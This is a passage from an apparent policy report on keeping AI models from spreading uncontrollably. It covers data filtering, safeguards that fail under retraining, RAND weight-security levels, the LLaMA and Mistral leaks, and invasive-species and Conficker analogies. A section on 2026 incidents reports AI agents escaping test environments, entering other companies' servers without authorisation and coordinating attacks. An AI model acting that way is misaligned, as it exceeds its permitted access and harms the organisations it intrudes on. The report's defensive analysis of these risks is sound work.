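For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and they still did poorly on questions in that field after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of material. They resisted retraining much better than models protected by earlier methods, although 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training text. The filtered models could still use dangerous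 information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

The largest model to receive similar treatment is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in its general data and security tasks in its training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming material. The company then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. The model solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with the security material, according to Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi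 model*.

Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro doubled its failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it still solved 81 per cent of the tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the 57 percentage points that the new training would otherwise have added. Anyone who wanted a slightly better hacking model could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7 per cent.

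The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot AI started filtering late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien's team filtered from the beginning. The subject also matters, because a model can't deduce an obscure laboratory result it has never read, but finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and repairing one.

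Self-replication is probably even harder to filter out, because it relies on everyday skills that programmers pay for, such as moving files and installing software. If data removal reduced the success of copying attempts in the same proportion as Moonshot's hacking score, by about a tenth, the population in the first growth example would double every 4.1 days instead of every 3.5.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless. According to Maier, it argued that better closed models had already been public for at least three months. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are consistent with that. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the model about equal to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three simulated networks with stronger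 defences than its earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached this level before, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot's rule has the same weakness as judging releases by marginal risk, because the limit rises every time a competitor releases something better.

Even so, the comparison Moonshot published is useful. Few developers report how a model scores without a safeguard, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the safeguard has any effect.

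### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Most safeguards in published models are behaviors learned late in training, such as refusing certain requests. The underlying ability remains in the weights, and retraining can make it usable again. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that even retraining meant only to adapt the model to a new task can weaken these safeguards. Evaluators often miss this because they test only the published version.

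Researchers have therefore tried to make safeguards that withstand retraining, so that misuse would require more computing power or skill than most people have. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that held up through hundreds of retraining steps. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the test could make this defence and another one fail. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports similar weaknesses.

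A published result of this kind shows that a safeguard survived the attacks its designers thought of. Such a safeguard may still be useful, because many people who would misuse a model won't bother to retrain it. But the result is weak evidence that the safeguard would stop a capable opponent, who can study its description before choosing an attack. Data removal holds up better because the weights contain less for an attacker to recover.

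### Random mutation and deliberate editing

Biological confinement has to withstand random mutation. Mutations aren't directed at a safeguard's weak point, and most don't affect the safeguard at all. This randomness makes an escape rate meaningful, and researchers can estimate the rate by counting the cells that escape.

Published models have no equivalent of the escape rate in bacteria. A person who wants to remove a limit reads the research, tries the most promising approach first, measures the result and tries again, rather than making random changes. An AI agent could do much the same. An escaped bacterium still has to outgrow its neighbours, but one person who removes a model's safeguard can post the altered weights for everyone else. Developers can usefully measure how much computing power, time and expertise it takes to remove a limit, compared with getting the same ability some other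 way.

Layering independent safeguards multiplies the protection against accidents, but for a person who holds the model file, the effort of removing them at best adds up. If each of three safeguards takes a skilled person a week to remove, removing all three takes three weeks, or less if the same retraining weakens several at once.

Even against accidents, a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second layer of protection. Suppose each of two layers fails once in 1,000 cases. If they are independent, both fail once in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that defeats both, such as a bug in software they share, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent layers. Improving either layer would hardly lower it.

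Developers who want layers to fail separately therefore need to have different organisations control them. One organisation could keep part of the key, a chip maker could control which machines qualify, and a cloud company could watch for unexpected copies. A thief would then have to defeat several parties, any of whom might notice and react. Publishing usable weights removes that advantage, because anyone who downloads them can try to defeat the remaining safeguards in private for as long as they like.

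## Keeping model weights from being stolen or leaked

A developer that never publishes a model's weights can keep control of the model as long as nobody else gets them. The security of the weights depends on who can reach them, how much data can leave the servers that hold them, and whether anyone would notice an unauthorised copy.

### Access, output and detection

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. To ease the conflict, RAND suggests software that lets researchers use the weights but makes them hard to copy.

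Limiting how much data servers can send out makes weights harder to steal, because a model's answers are short and its weights fill terabytes. If the servers holding a model as large as Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) could send out no more than 1 megabyte a second, a thief using the whole allowance would need 18 days to remove the weights, compared with three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. But the cap would also limit the model to about 250,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. That is enough for 5,000 simultaneous replies at a comfortable reading speed of 50 tokens a second, but far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others said they would hamper legitimate use and achieve little. Both views could be right, depending on how much traffic a model handles.

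SecurityWeek points out that a developer might never learn its weights were stolen, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The main defence is to log every use of the weights and look for unusual patterns, which is easier if the developer keeps few copies and knows where they all are.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five levels of security by the attacker that each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

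| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with every copy on the network monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that restricts copying, and two independent layers of security |
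| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

The experts mostly agreed on what the first two levels require, but they disagreed about whether setting requirements for the highest levels made sense. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. RAND offers the lists as a starting point for security teams and warns that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. For example, a developer might guard its main copy well and still lose the weights through a less protected second copy.

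RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. One difficulty is that a model on an isolated network can't answer customers over the internet, and RAND wanted more research on how to serve customers at SL5. The first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026, so specialists were still working out the requirements two years later.

### What developers have disclosed

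Outsiders know little about which level each company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and could only estimate it. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this was likely to become less common. A company that does this falls short of RAND's benchmark for SL2.

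In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its own security standard, ASL-3. It described more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope. ASL-3 therefore covers less than RAND's similarly named SL3, which includes insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale and recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The recommendations apply to models that cross certain thresholds of danger, and they don't describe the protection the company's present models have.

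Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, but an independent assessor could check and publish their security level without helping a thief much.

### The LLaMA leak

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights. Applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry needed Meta's approval and had to accept a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so no single company hosts it. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy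 of sharing models with researchers.

Other users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share software and models, and Meta began asking for its removal. On 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about a project it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. Many users had already copied the project, and GitHub applied the complaint to the entire network of 403 projects.

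A takedown request of this kind relies on copyright. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* explains that if a user objects, the site restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. It also says that copyright generally doesn't protect data, so a user could argue that it doesn't cover weights. Even an undisputed request affects only the site that receives it. Meta could make LLaMA harder to find, but it couldn't delete the model from the computers of people who had downloaded it, and they could keep sharing it.

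In June two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak. Their letter (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023) asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had considered giving them access through an interface instead. The senators doubted that Meta had tried hard to prevent a leak, since its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, in July for anyone to download. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can't recall leaked weights, but weak evidence about how well a company could guard weights it was determined to keep private.

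### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted an unfamiliar model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The model did remarkably well in users' tests, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it beat every language model except GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, on one benchmark.

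Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that the model was theirs. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked file was a compressed version of an old model, with its weights stored as less precise numbers. Mensch didn't demand its removal and only suggested on the Hugging Face page that the poster might credit Mistral. The file was still there when VentureBeat published, and another user had already converted it back into an uncompressed format.

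Mistral had put a watermark in the file. A watermark can help a company prove that a model is its own or trace which customer leaked it, and the risk of being traced may deter some people, but a watermark doesn't stop a copy from running. Mistral also had little reason to attempt a recall because it had better models on the way.

Both leaks began with people outside the developer who had received the file legitimately. Neither required anything like the skill that RAND's upper levels are meant to resist. An intelligence agency that stole a model might well keep it secret from rivals, in which case only one more party would have the weights. A researcher or customer who posts them online makes them available to everyone. Strict limits on who receives the file may therefore do more to prevent uncontrolled copying than the most expensive defences against foreign states, though a state that holds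 stolen weights can also leak them.

### Security incidents in 2026

In October 2026, AI agents run by the security company Cathedral entered some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme inviting outsiders to look for security flaws. The agents reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting. Anthropic said the agents had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models.

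Anthropic also said that Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, before getting in through another company's product. Anthropic's monitoring detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Cathedral called the result a warning to American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and broken the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the newspaper. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The intrusion is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, because the agents got into a different part of the company.

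On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September. The company reported it to the FBI and fired the engineer. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for.

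Messages and conversations can help a rival even if the weights are never stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how that makes AI systems better, which is spread across documents, code and what people know, and can leak in a brief conversation. A competitor who learned a better training method this way could build a comparable model without stealing one.

The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face started inside a developer's systems. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that two OpenAI agents accessed Hugging Face's servers without authorisation, and that Anthropic then reviewed its own models' behaviour. As the title indicates, Anthropic's Claude had also escaped a test environment and entered other companies' systems. Crawley and Tanaka describe how OpenAI's agents coordinated attacks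 through a shared message board, and conclude that agents can collectively adopt harmful intermediate goals in pursuit of a reward.

These accounts describe agents entering other organisations' systems, and they don't report any weights leaving with the agents. RAND's levels classify attackers, such as hackers, employees and states, by the resources behind an operation. A developer that runs agents on its own infrastructure also has to protect the weights from those agents, which start inside and may have legitimate access to many tools. An agent that can send commands to an outside server still might not be able to send out a terabyte of data, so limits on outgoing data could protect the weights even after other barriers had failed.

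### How much time custody buys

Securing weights doesn't help with models that are already public. RAND leaves them out of its security scale because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The developer of a closed model has to keep every copy safe all the time, and a single theft can't be undone. A 10 per cent annual chance of theft would mean a chance of about 3.5 per cent over four months and 27 per cent over three years.

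The average lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index is also four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro became public roughly five months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched in some hacking tests. On this view, expensive security mostly protects the developer's commercial lead.

The view is too dismissive. An average over many skills can hide a much longer lag in a particular dangerous one. A thief might also take an unreleased model and gain more than four months. And the lag is short only because several companies choose to publish very capable models. If they stopped, out of caution or because a government made them, stolen weights would become a much more important source of copies. Binding weights to approved hardware would make a stolen file less useful, but few developers can yet rely on that alone.

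Even a four-month delay is valuable if defenders use it to secure the machines that copies would need. In the first growth example, the population stops growing once attempts to add copies are only a third as likely to succeed. Suppose the success rate falls in proportion to the number of badly secured machines. If owners fix 5 per cent of the remaining machines each week, they need about 21 weeks to reach that point, which is longer than the delay. At 7 per cent a week, they need about 15 weeks, which leaves two weeks to spare. Companies with a security team might manage that pace, but owners of cheap TV boxes, which may never receive an update, almost certainly would not.

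Defenders also need to know how long they have to prepare. If a theft of the weights goes unnoticed, they may be counting on time they no longer have. Prompt detection and legal duties to report a theft therefore help defenders as well as helping to catch the thief. To use their head start, defenders also need access to the closed model, which the developer can offer through an interface like the one the senators suggested to Meta.

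## Finding and removing what has spread: invasive species and computer worms

If copies of a model escape and start to multiply, somebody has to find and remove them. Conservationists do similar work without a central enforcer when they remove invasive animals and plants, and so do computer security specialists when they fight worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without a person's help.

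### The stages of an invasion

Biologists divide an invasion into four stages. People carry a species out of its natural range (transport), it arrives in a new region (introduction), it forms a self-sustaining population (establishment), and the population expands (spread). The species policies described below follow *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), a report for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity.

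| Stage | Main policy for species | Equivalent for AI copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | Prevention, through controls on trade and shipping | Guarding weights and deciding which to publish |
| Introduction | Border inspection, early detection and rapid response | Noticing the first unauthorised copies and cutting them off |
| Establishment | Eradication while the population is small | Removing every active copy |
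| Spread | Containment and long-term control | Securing machines and removing copies indefinitely |

People have introduced more than 37,000 species that became established in new regions, and researchers have documented harm from only about 3,500 of them. But a species can look harmless for a long time before it spreads. One small clam introduced to the western United States stayed scarce and local for over 50 years, then multiplied rapidly after an invasive crab ate its main competitor. A population of AI copies might likewise stay small until somebody discovers a new security flaw or publishes a better model.

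Waiting to act against invasive species is expensive. Roy and colleagues estimate that invasions cost the world more than 423 billion dollars in 2019, and that the cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970. Damage made up 92 per cent of the total and management only 8 per cent, or about 34 billion dollars. These shares don't prove that more spending on management would pay for itself, but they also find that prevention is the most cost-effective policy and that eradication is generally cheaper than permanent control.

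Most countries (83 per cent) have no national law specifically about invasive species, and 45 per cent spend nothing on managing them. Poor border inspection in one country also makes its neighbours' inspections less effective, because a species that establishes itself there can often cross the border on its own.

### When eradication works

In 1995 the Australian researchers Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien set out conditions for eradicating a pest. Hunters must remove the animals faster than the animals reproduce at every population density, no new animals can arrive, and every breeding animal must be within reach of the traps or poison. The hunters also need a way to detect the last few animals, the benefits must justify the cost, and public support must last until the end.

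The words "at every population density" matter because scarce animals are harder to find. Suppose a population of 10,000 grows by 30 per cent each year, and trappers remove half of the animals after each year's growth. The population shrinks by 35 per cent a year and falls below 500 in seven years. If the trappers can then catch only 20 per cent a year, the population starts to grow again (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). They could hold it at around 500 for as long as somebody paid them, but they would never eradicate it.

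Trappers who eradicate a species lose their jobs. When Britain set out in 1981 to eradicate the coypu, a large South American rodent that had escaped from fur farms, the organisers therefore promised the trappers a substantial bonus for finishing. The trappers succeeded by 1989.

Eradication has worked best on islands. Roy and colleagues count 1,550 documented attempts on 998 islands over the past century, and 88 per cent succeeded. They find no fully successful programme against an established species in the sea, where currents keep bringing new arrivals and nobody can reach every individual. The island figure probably overstates how well eradication works a little, because conservationists choose islands where they expect to succeed and may not publish their failures.

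A data centre is more like an island, because it has a known owner, a limited number of machines and staff who can inspect all of them. Household devices are more like the sea since, as Nolan points out, no company controls where a small open-weight model runs. It might therefore be realistic to remove every unauthorised copy from the large cloud companies, even if not from people's homes.

The last few AI copies might be easier to find than the last few coypus, since a scan that recognises a copy works as well on the last machine as on the first, provided it can reach it. But keeping new copies out is much harder, because anyone who still has the weights can start another outbreak. Dormant seeds pose a similar problem with invasive plants, since they can survive in the soil for years. A weights file on a disconnected disk is even harder to find, because it produces no network traffic.

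A replicator can be eliminated from the world at large while laboratories still hold it, as happened with smallpox. Only two laboratories officially keep the smallpox virus, but thousands of people may have copies of a popular open-weight model. The authorities could eliminate an outbreak of such a model, but they would have to be ready for the next one.

### Banned species and rules for carriers

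Governments can try to keep invasive species out by listing the ones they don't want or by regulating whatever might carry them. The European Union's Regulation 1143/2014 uses a list. Nobody may import, keep, breed, transport, sell or release a listed species without special permission, and member states must act quickly to eradicate a listed species when it first appears. The list grew from 37 species in 2016 to 114 in 2025. By the regulation's own estimate, Europe has about 12,000 alien species, of which 10 to 15 per cent are invasive, so the list covers at most a tenth of the invasive species. Adding a species also requires a risk assessment and the agreement of member states, and the species can keep spreading in the meantime.

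The Ballast Water Management Convention regulates water that can carry invasive species between ports. Ships take on this water for stability and release it at a later port, along with anything living in it. Countries adopted the convention in 2004, and it came into force in 2017. It now requires ships to treat the water so that each cubic metre contains fewer than ten living organisms above a certain size, whatever their species. Inspectors in port can check a ship's equipment and records. Member countries also apply the rules to visiting ships from countries that have not joined, so a shipowner can't avoid them by registering a ship in one of those countries.

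A rule on a carrier can work well without anyone predicting the next invader. Between 1959 and 2006, researchers discovered a new alien species in North America's Great Lakes every seven months on average. After Canada and the United States introduced ballast water rules in 2006 and 2008, new arrivals fell by 85 per cent, to about one every four years. These regional rules came before the ballast water convention took effect, and Roy and colleagues say it is too early to assess the convention's effect worldwide. The convention also doesn't cover species attached to ships' hulls or other surfaces, which is how they estimate nearly 70 per cent of established marine invaders arrived.

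A ban list suits species that identifiable traders import on purpose, such as pets and garden plants. A government could similarly give websites that host AI models a list of models they must not offer. But a list does little against species that arrive as stowaways, or against an AI system that copies itself onto a badly secured machine. Retraining a listed model would also change its file enough to defeat a simple check against known files. Rules about the security of machines are more promising against self-replication, because they work on models that nobody has identified as dangerous.

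### The smuggled rabbit virus

New Zealand's experience with rabbit calicivirus shows that a ban may achieve little when determined people can get what it forbids. Rabbits introduced by European settlers were destroying pasture in the dry hills of the South Island. In 1996 a group of farming organisations and local authorities applied to import the virus, which had escaped from the Australian trial on Wardang Island. On 2 July 1997 a senior official at the agriculture ministry refused, partly because too little was known about how well the virus would work in New Zealand.

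Somebody smuggled the virus in anyway, and in late August officials confirmed it in dead rabbits near the town of Cromwell. The government briefly tried to contain it, gave up, and in September made spreading it legal.

The farmers' virus killed a great many rabbits in some places and far fewer in others. Survivors became immune, numbers recovered in many areas, and in 2018 the authorities released another strain, this time with approval. An organised release of the first strain might have worked better, but the smugglers left no one else the chance to try it.

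The ban restrained the people who expected to gain most by breaking it, and one successful smuggler was enough to bring the virus in. Model weights are even easier to import because nobody has to carry them through an airport. The comparison is weaker on motive. Farmers wanted the virus to spread, but few AI users would benefit from uncontrolled replicators, except perhaps criminals who could earn money from hijacked machines.

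### How companies contained Conficker

The response to the Conficker worm is a well-documented case of private organisations cooperating against self-replicating software. Most of what follows comes from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. The report relies on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also reviewed a draft, so it may be biased in their favour.

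The Conficker worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. On the evening of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to enter a monitoring network run by the research institute SRI International, and by nine the next morning the rate had reached 115,000 an hour. The security firm Qualys estimated in January 2009 that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Millions of pirated copies of Windows could not receive it.

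The worm was building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. Each day the infected machines checked a new set of 250 internet addresses for instructions. Researchers who had analysed the worm could predict the addresses, so defenders could register them before the worm's author did. The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet in 2008 but ran out of money after about two weeks.

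This time the defenders worked together. Microsoft approached the companies that manage address endings such as .com, .org and .biz. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, waived its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Antivirus companies, university researchers and the volunteer-run Shadowserver Foundation tracked infections, and China's registry quickly agreed to block addresses ending in .cn. The group announced itself on 12 February 2009, and Microsoft offered 250,000 dollars for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. No member could compel another to act, and ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* later described trust as critical to the operation.

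The author soon released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day, starting on 1 April, under 116 endings. Most of these endings belonged to individual countries, so the group needed help from more than 100 national registries and had less than three weeks to get it. Most registries helped, but some wanted a court order before touching an address that somebody already owned, and a few said their national rules forbade them to cooperate. On 1 April, the group blocked every address.

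In March the group's members twice failed to register an address they should have taken, and more machines received the new version. Nearly a million computers eventually moved to it. The group also occasionally shut down a legitimate website by mistake, but quickly restored it. Volunteers did much of the work at night and at weekends, with no agreed end date.

Members regarded keeping the botnet out of its author's control as their greatest success, but they only partly achieved it. The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, and on 8 April the author used this to install spam software and fake security products. Nobody knows why the author didn't do more. The publicity may have deterred the author, or a larger attack may never have been planned.

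The group was much less successful at cleaning infected machines, and millions still carried the worm in 2010. In 2015 Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after the defenders had taken over the addresses and long after the attackers had abandoned the worm. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

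The Conficker group's failure to clean enough infected machines is more relevant to AI copies than its success in blocking addresses. Blocking worked because the infected machines needed instructions from outside. An agent that carries its own weights can decide for itself what to do next, so cutting off its contact with whoever released it might not stop it. Defenders would have to clean the machines it runs on.

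*Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes AI agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a model running elsewhere. These files are far easier to copy than model weights, but the agents would be easier to cut off because they stop working if they lose access to the model. The companies that provide models could therefore act against them as the address registries did against Conficker. The companies would need to act together, because an agent refused by one provider could try another. Even then, an agent could avoid them all if it found an open-weight model on an unprotected server.

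### Devices that nobody updates

A patch existed for the computers on which Conficker spread, but many cheap household devices never get one. In December 2024 Germany's information security agency found malicious software called BadBox preinstalled on up to 30,000 devices in the country, including digital picture frames and media players. The agency ordered the larger internet providers to divert the devices' traffic away from the criminals' servers, and it advised owners to disconnect the devices. In July 2025 Google sued over a later version, which it said had infected more than 10 million Android devices, many of them unbranded TV boxes.

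Careless owners don't deserve most of the blame for this. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) lists weak default passwords, unreliable support from manufacturers, and devices that stay in use long after updates have stopped. Some organisations can't replace or patch equipment quickly because of the cost or the need to have it certified again. Many devices can't record suspicious activity. Owners also have little reason to act, since the harm from a hijacked device falls mostly on other people.

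A worm written for one kind of device usually can't use another. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself, so the variety of devices would offer less protection. Their installation test supports this, though a replicator would also have to gain access to the devices.

### Who would notice, and who may act

Who is best placed to detect copies depends on where the copies are. According to experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security staff at a company that monitors its network might notice the transfer of hundreds of gigabytes of weights. But a compressed model with 8 billion weights takes up only about 4 gigabytes, no more than many films, and an internet provider would have little reason to question a TV box downloading that much.

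Someone who finds a copy doesn't necessarily have the right to remove it. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms, and an internet provider can often disconnect a household with an infected device. But in most countries, a researcher who entered somebody else's computer to delete a copy would be breaking the law, even with good intentions.

Police can get legal permission to remove malware from other people's computers. PlugX is malware that spreads on USB drives, and its operators had left many infected machines behind. French investigators and the security company Sekoia found a way to make it delete itself. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used this method, under American court warrants, to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. Those warrants did not cover machines abroad, so other countries had to decide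 under their own laws whether to do the same.

AI copies could be harder to remove in this way. PlugX contained a command for deleting itself, which a modified AI agent might lack. The authorities would also have to distinguish unauthorised copies from lawful ones, since one person may have downloaded an open-weight model deliberately while another has the same file without knowing it. Deleting every copy would destroy legitimate work, so investigators would need evidence of how each copy had arrived or what it was doing.

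Biologists sometimes control an invasive species by releasing one of its natural enemies. This has succeeded in more than 60 per cent of documented cases involving invasive plants and invertebrates, usually with an enemy that attacks only the target. Releasing one computer worm to remove another has a poor record. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, which removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch, but generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to help. A self-spreading AI cleaner would have the same fault, and others could modify it, so defenders would do better to use tools that stay where their operators put them.

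*Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone) compares robots and vehicles abandoned by their owners to invasive species. Released pets probably founded the population of Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades, and Florida now pays hunters to kill the snakes. The paper proposes licences, identification tags, kill switches, penalties for release and bounties for removal for AI-controlled objects. Tags and kill switches suit a delivery robot better than a weights file, because anyone who holds the file can edit them out. Bounties might help people find copies, but paying for each copy would reward people for making more. Paying for the first report of a new outbreak would avoid most of that problem.

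### Device-security law as a carrier rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates connected products much as the ballast convention regulates ships. It requires manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The requirements are the same whether the threat is a criminal, an ordinary worm or an AI agent. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the other duties apply from December 2027. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

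The law has some effect outside Europe, because a manufacturer that secures a product for European customers may sell the same version elsewhere. But the comparison with ships is limited, because port inspectors see a ship repeatedly, whereas regulators may never examine a TV box ordered from an overseas seller and have no practical way to inspect it once it is in someone's home. Sellers of unbranded devices are also the hardest to fine, and those devices are probably the easiest targets.

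Most of the Act's requirements don't apply to products already on the market before December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them. If owners replace a sixth of their older devices each year, almost half will still be in use four years later ((5/6)^4 ≈ 0.48). The Act may therefore substantially reduce the number of easy targets in the 2030s, but it will do much less against replicators that appear in the next year or two. Internet providers could protect people sooner by blocking infected devices, as Germany required with BadBox.

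### Preparing for replicators that stay

Anthropic advises preparing for permanent replicators as well as hardening systems, and the history of Conficker supports this advice. Years after its author abandoned it, the worm was still on nearly a million machines, although a patch and free removal tools existed. The advice still deserves careful examination, because it could make failure seem acceptable and give developers an excuse to do less about prevention. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it may benefit if people come to fear small open-weight ones.

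The two parts of the advice support each other. A secure device resists the first outbreak and every later one, and securing more devices leaves fewer machines where a permanent population could live. But hardening leaves existing copies running, so defenders also need a way to clean machines.

There may be time for a rapid response between the first infection and permanent control. If copies doubled every four days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's forecast for household devices, ten would become a million in about 66 days, whereas Conficker was out of control overnight. Two months is long enough to find an outbreak and act, but probably not to negotiate who may act, what evidence they need and how to reach registries or providers in 100 countries. The Conficker group had to improvise those arrangements during the emergency, and its members later recommended formal channels for warning governments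 and other affected groups.

Barnett accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm, and spending heavily to remove the last copy of one that only slowed down TV boxes might be a waste. For a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, most of the effort has to go into prevention, because keeping the number of copies low would still leave the model available.

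## Norms, company pledges and national laws against uncontrolled copying

The best time to stop a dangerous model from spreading is before its release, while researchers, companies and funders can still decide whether to release it. No authority can compel all of them to withhold it, but they may do so anyway because colleagues would condemn them for releasing it, because they have pledged not to, or because the law where they work forbids it.

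### What a norm needs

A norm is a shared expectation that the members of a group enforce on one another. It is most likely to hold when people can tell exactly which act it forbids, others find out about breaches, and offenders then lose something, such as their reputation or a grant. A few laboratories that know each other can also monitor one another, which thousands of strangers can't do. A large group may still follow a norm if a breach would hurt nearly everyone, because its members then have their own reason to comply.

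Someone considering breaking a norm can weigh the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. By this measure, norms against uncontrolled copying are weak. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights will certainly be noticed, but companies that have done so have so far lost little and gained users. Someone who secretly releases a self-replicating agent risks prison but has a fair chance of staying anonymous.

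### How biologists have restrained themselves

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, but nobody knew whether the results could cause disease. In July that year Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

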